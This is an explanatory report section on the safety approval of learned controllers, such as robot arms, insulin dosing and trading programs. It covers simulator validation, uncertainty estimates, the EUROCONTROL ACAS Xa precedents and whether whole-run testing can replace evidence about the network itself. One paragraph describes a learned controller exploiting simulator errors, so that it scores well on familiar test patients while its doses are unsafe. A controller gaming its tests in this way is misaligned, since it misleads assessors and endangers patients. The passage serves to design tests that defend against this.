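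That support includes verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with real runs. The makers also estimate the uncertainty in both and argue that the comparison is relevant to the conditions in which they will use the model. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational models in device applications follows the same approach. It covers models built from physical or biological mechanisms but not stand-alone machine learning models, so a learned simulator would need some other justification.

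A braking test on the robot arm shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the simulator predicts that the arm stops in $S = 22.5$ centimetres, and the average of several real stops is $D = 24$. The difference $E = S - D$ is −1.5 centimetres. A related ASME standard, V&V 20, combines the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurements:

$$u = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}$$

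If these are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 centimetres, $u$ is about 1.1. The simulator's error then probably lies within $E \pm 2u$, or between −3.8 and 0.8 centimetres, so the real arm may stop almost 4 centimetres later than the simulated one. This hardly matters if the smallest margin in the simulated runs is 10 centimetres, but it matters a great deal if the margin is 3, because the error could exceed it. The comparison is of little use if the engineers tested the arm with an empty gripper and it will carry five-kilogram parts in the factory.

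The scenario model needs validation, as does the physics model. EUROCONTROL compared its generated encounters with real ones and had two outside organisations examine samples. But agreement in ordinary conditions is weak evidence about rare ones, as the underestimate of low blood sugar showed. For the trading program, an assessor can compare simulated price falls with data from thousands of real sales on normal days, but from very few during a crash.

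### Trajectory checks in the approval sequence

The precedents suggest where checks on whole runs belong in an approval process for a learned system:

| Step | What trajectory checks add | What they cannot replace | Who would judge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Dangers that build up over a run, such as runaway selling | A search for dangers outside the simulator, such as a dropped part | Safety engineers, with the workers, nurses or traders involved |
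| Requirements | An exact rule for a whole run, such as a minimum distance throughout a reach | A decision on how much risk is tolerable | Experts in the task and, where it sets limits, the regulator |
| Component tests | Realistic inputs, taken from closed-loop runs | Records of the training data and tests on real images | A team independent of the developers |
| Integrated tests | A failure rate, or a comparison with the existing system | Physical trials, which also test the simulator | Independent testers and specialists in simulation |
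| Approval decision | Results stated in terms of the harm itself | The rest of the assurance case | A regulator or notified body, or a bank's own validators |
| Monitoring in service | Real runs to compare with the simulated ones | Investigation of incidents and of events missing from the logs | The operator and maker, with review by the regulator |

Trajectory checks contribute most in the integrated tests, because no earlier step examines the closed loop. Their value still depends on the earlier steps. If the hazard analysis overlooks falling parts, the simulator will probably not contain any, and millions of runs without a failure will not reveal the omission.

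Testing independently of the training simulator matters more for a learned controller than it did for ACAS Xa, because a learned controller can exploit the simulator's mistakes. An insulin controller trained on the 2008 virtual patients could learn to give doses that are safe only because those patients rarely reach very low glucose levels. It would score well in a test on the same patients despite this error. Assessors should therefore keep some scenarios secret and, where possible, use a second simulator with different equations.

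The bank's validators are in the weakest position to do this, because nobody outside the bank normally approves its trading program. An exchange or a supervisor could maintain a shared set of market scenarios, as EUROCONTROL does for aircraft encounters, but people would have to agree on how the simulated traders respond to a sale.

### Could trajectory evidence replace evidence about the network?

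The argument for letting trajectory evidence replace other evidence is that safety requirements concern harms such as collisions and overdoses, and a network's accuracy matters only through its effect on them. Zheng and colleagues argue that strong benchmark results for a model do not show that the whole system behaves correctly, and that even a proof about the model is useful only when engineers connect it to a requirement on the system. If the complete system has passed millions of realistic runs, a log of training settings may add little.

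The ACAS Xa case gives this argument some support. European authorities accepted a system whose advice came from a calculation rather than hand-written rules, largely because of how it performed in encounters. But they also had evidence about components, since the tracking software was validated separately and manufacturers had to test their implementations.

One reason to keep such evidence is that simulations can leave some scenarios uncovered. EUROCONTROL had recorded too few encounters with three or more aircraft to build a model of them, so it relied on American simulations instead. Even when a model exists, it can require an impractical number of runs. EUROCONTROL estimated that, with an older encounter model, it would need about 420 million encounters to show a difference between the systems above 30,000 feet.

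Evidence about the component can help testers choose which runs to try. In the earlier example, a grey glove appears in three reaches per 1,000, and the person detector misses a tenth of them. A tester who samples ordinary reaches needs about 10,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one miss. If records show that the training data contain hardly any grey gloves, the tester can get about the same chance from 30 reaches with such gloves. Those reaches may be complete runs, so the trajectory check still finds the fault, but the tester used the training records to choose them.

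Simulator error is more serious for a system that reads images. The encounters gave ACAS Xa numbers such as distance and height, and engineers can add measurement errors to these fairly easily. A simulated camera image may look right to a person but differ from a real one in details that a network uses. Tests on real images avoid this problem, but they do not show what happens after the system makes a mistake.

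Both the system and its surroundings can change after approval. Simulation lets developers test a retrained system on the same encounters as before, although EUROCONTROL's safety runs took about three months on cloud computers, and repeated use of one test set lets developers tune a network to it. A predetermined change control plan could specify fresh scenarios for each update. Changes in the surroundings are harder to handle, because the scenarios themselves go out of date. EUROCONTROL built its new model partly because aircraft types, speeds and routes had changed since the earlier models were built.

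Monitoring has to detect such changes, but methods for monitoring learned systems are still immature. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of mechanisms for controlling learned systems in use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The review also notes that a model can get worse while ordinary measures of the computer's health look normal.

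*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes analysing the whole system and then the learned component in detail. Using both analyses is better supported than replacing all component evidence with trajectory evidence. Good trajectory evidence could reasonably replace structural coverage, which reveals little about a network, and some of the process records that learning assurance requires. It cannot replace data records, tests on real sensor inputs or a check that the installed network matches the tested one. These are also the easiest ways to find out that the simulated system differs from the one on the factory floor.
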